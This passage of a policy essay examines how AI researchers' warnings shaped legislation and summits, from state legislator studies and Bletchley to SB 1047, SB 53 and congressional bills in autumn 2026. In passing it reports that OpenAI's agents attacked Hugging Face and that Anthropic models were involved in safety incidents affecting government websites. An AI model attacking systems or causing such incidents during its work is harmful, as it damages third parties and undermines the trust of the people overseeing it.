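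Engagement meant clicking on the fact sheet or story, clicking to register for the webinar, or attending it. These actions don't show how a legislator would vote, because a staff member may have done the clicking, and a legislator can read about a danger and decide it is exaggerated. The control email also offered less to open, which could explain part of the increase.

Another experiment came closer to measuring decisions. Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that he had worked for a caucus in a southern state legislature and briefed about 75 legislators on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and randomly chose four for each legislator to test whether a briefing changed their position on a bill. The Niskanen Center presents the results as evidence that policymakers follow informed expertise. However, these briefings were private and came from someone working for the legislators'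 own colleagues, a connection that a professor speaking on television lacks.

### How AI became partisan in the states

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, also reports a survey that followed the email experiment. In late 2021 and early 2022, 129 state legislative offices responded, only about 2% of those invited. The two parties agreed on the general problem. Overall, 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% called its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed about the remedy, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferring formal government regulation to softer oversight.

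The parties also differed over whom to listen to. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, and academics slightly lower. But on AI's ethical and social effects, both parties ranked academics second out of seven groups.

Jacobson and colleagues then studied four bills that became law. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on algorithms that assess defendants before trial met resistance when they warned about racial bias. They argued for transparency instead, dropped the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, and won a unanimous vote. In Colorado in 2021, no academics testified on a bill about insurance pricing, and it passed on a party-line vote. The following year, six academics testified for limits on facial recognition, and some Republicans supported the bill.

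The academics may have helped, but the two Colorado bills differed in other ways. Ten insurance associations opposed the first or asked for major changes, while only two witnesses spoke against the second. Jacobson and colleagues also left out bills that failed. The study still suggests a difficulty for AI safety, because a general warning about unknown dangers can appeal to both parties, but controlling a dangerous technology usually takes strong regulation, which divides them.

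### The UK summit and the International AI Safety Report

The British government responded unusually quickly to the warnings of 2023. In its white paper that March, it promised a "pro-innovation" approach and mentioned existential risk only in passing. On 24 May Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk appeared six days later, and in early June Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety.

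In a speech that October, Sunak quoted the statement in full. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk and that he would not rush to regulate. A week later, at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Unlike the statement, the declaration did not use the word "extinction", and it included concerns about bias and privacy. These changes allowed both the United States and China to sign.

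The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report and asked Bengio to chair it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. A second edition followed in February 2026. Bengio puts the chance of catastrophe at about 20%, but the 2025 report gives no such figure for loss of control. It records that some experts think loss of control is implausible, some think it is likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because of its severity. The report also does not recommend policies. In Pielke's terms, Bengio acted as an honest broker in chairing it, although he campaigns for particular laws elsewhere.

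Researchers probably had more influence here than in most cases, because the government adopted their language within weeks of their warnings. But Britain had set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models in April, before Hinton left Google or Sunak met the company heads. ChatGPT had already made AI a priority. Sunak also wanted an international role for Britain after Brexit, and a summit offered one. The warnings probably had more effect on the summit's focus on safety than on Britain's decision to act on AI.

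This influence was also easy to reverse. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of safety. Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. Both governments also removed "safety" from the names of the institutes they had founded in 2023, though the institutes kept testing models.

### California's SB 1047

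In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have exposed them to lawsuits if their negligence led to a disaster. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, so the link between warning and bill was unusually direct.

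Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill. Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng opposed it. Li, the Stanford scientist whose image collection helped start the boom in neural networks, feared that it would hurt universities and developers who share their models freely. Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone.

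Wiener weakened the bill after criticism from companies including Anthropic, dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

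Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. The first objection resembles Ng's argument. Newsom also mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and he had heard objections from Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress. How much each of these influenced him is unknown. Turing Award winners had taken both sides, so he could have cited eminent scientists for either decision.

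The researchers still had influence after the veto. Newsom asked Li, who had opposed the first bill, and two other academics to lead a group on AI policy. The group's 2025 report helped shape a new Wiener bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The new law is milder, and both sides could mostly accept it. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down.

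### Washington in autumn 2026

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation thread within days by calling for action, Ough reports. Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes what followed Amodei's essay of 12 September. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said he had spoken that night to the Democrat Amy Klobuchar about legislation they were working on. The Republican senator John Kennedy planned to propose a mandatory "kill switch". Donald Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy".

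The idea of "pacing" AI development had been passing between researchers and officials since July, when employees of AI companies used the word in their open letter. On 4 September, before Coxon's thread, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a statement calling on the leading laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. Amodei then linked to the employees' letter in his essay and asked governments to make other companies accept outside evaluators, as Anthropic had.

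On 29 September the companies signed an accord at the White House. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it advocated steps similar to his proposal for evaluators. His idea reached an official text in 17 days, but it lost its force because the accord was voluntary. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

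On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that an employee of OpenAI and another of Google DeepMind publicly supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

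The bill also widened the meaning of "superintelligence," which researchers usually reserve for AI that far exceeds the best human minds. Sanders and Casar include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Depending on how a regulator measured human performance, this definition might cover models that companies already sell.

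Amodei's proposals grew stricter over the year. In June he asked for mandatory testing that went beyond Trump's executive order, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. On 30 November he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, but still opposed a general pause.

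### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather make companies liable for the harm their products do than have a regulator approve models in advance. He called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, because small developers can't absorb its fixed costs as large laboratories can.

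The objection is reasonable in principle, but its strength depends on whom the rules cover. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June framework applied only to models above a threshold of computing power, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. A start-up would meet neither financial condition. In October, though, Anthropic had a draft bill circulating in Congress, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If the draft relied on computing power alone, he had a point, since a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. A strict size limit would address his concern, but it would also exempt dangerous small models, which was one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047.

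The suspicion extends beyond Trump's advisers. Noah (2026) argues from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that Trump is foolish to oppose regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

By late October, politicians in both parties were tired of the heads of AI companies. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes the Republican senator Bernie Moreno complaining of Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary" and the Democrat Ro Khanna saying that nobody could trust billionaires to keep people safe. Officials were also annoyed that Amodei had attended the White House gathering in September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic replied that it had briefed them once its reviews were complete.

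Anthropic's draft bill made matters worse by including federal preemption, which the company had broadly opposed and which would override state AI laws. A senior Anthropic official later backed away from parts of the draft. The draft also defined a catastrophe by a number of deaths, as California's law already did. The table shows how descriptions of the danger changed from a public warning to declarations and bills.

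| Text | Harm it describes |
|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Human extinction |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage |
| SB 53, 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | At least 50 deaths |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | The "disempowerment of humanity", including the overthrow of the US government |

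Most of the later texts describe a harm far smaller than extinction because lawyers need one that a court could recognise. But a number that helps a court can sound callous to newspaper readers, and the 50-death threshold in Anthropic's draft drew a backlash.

### Warnings, incidents or elections?

The warnings were only one cause of the activity in Washington. In June, Amodei had asked Congress to give the government power to block dangerous models, with little result. By September, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and this attack, rather than Coxon's thread, led the Republican senator Josh Hawley to investigate OpenAI. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and former technology executive, told the Associated Press that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

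A bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan supports the same conclusion. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a federal AI law that would override state laws. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Trahan wrote that the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cybersecurity moved her to join him. She was responding to a demonstrated ability, although she learned of it from a company that also warns about AI.

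The coming midterm elections gave politicians another motive. Democratic senator Chris Murphy told Curi that his party should make an issue of the AI industry's political spending and data centres. Democrats would have had reason to attack AI companies that autumn even if no researcher had warned of extinction.

The Sanders–Casar bill appeared 15 days after Coxon's thread. Parker Thayer, who had accused AI safety funders of promoting the thread, found the timing suspicious. But the bill would create a federal department, so work on it probably began much earlier. Coxon is more likely to have helped publicize the bill than to have influenced its contents. The warnings seem to have given politicians terms and proposed remedies, while incidents and the election gave them reasons to use both.

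### A small network or a rich industry?

Critics have complained since 2023 that a small group of funders has too much access to government. That October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Two months later it reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. In Britain, more than 100 campaigners, unions and researchers wrote to Sunak that the Bletchley summit had shut out the people AI was already affecting.

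The critics are right that funders gain access to policymakers. Congressional offices have few people who understand AI, so a funder who pays for some of them can affect what legislators hear without persuading voters. Haas described something close to this, and it is fair to ask whether one foundation should choose so many of a government's experts. But a fellowship doesn't prove influence over any particular decision, and Trump cancelled Biden's order soon after he returned to office.

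Defenders reply that the industry spends far more. Meta alone spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and the political group Leading the Future started with over $100 million. But some industry money supports the safety side. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Comparing "safety" money with "industry" money therefore counts some companies on both sides.

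Spending totals are also a poor measure of influence, because a fellow who advises one senator may have more influence than a million dollars of advertising, or none. Officials' meeting records and successive drafts of a bill would be better evidence, since they can show who met a legislator and which words changed afterwards.
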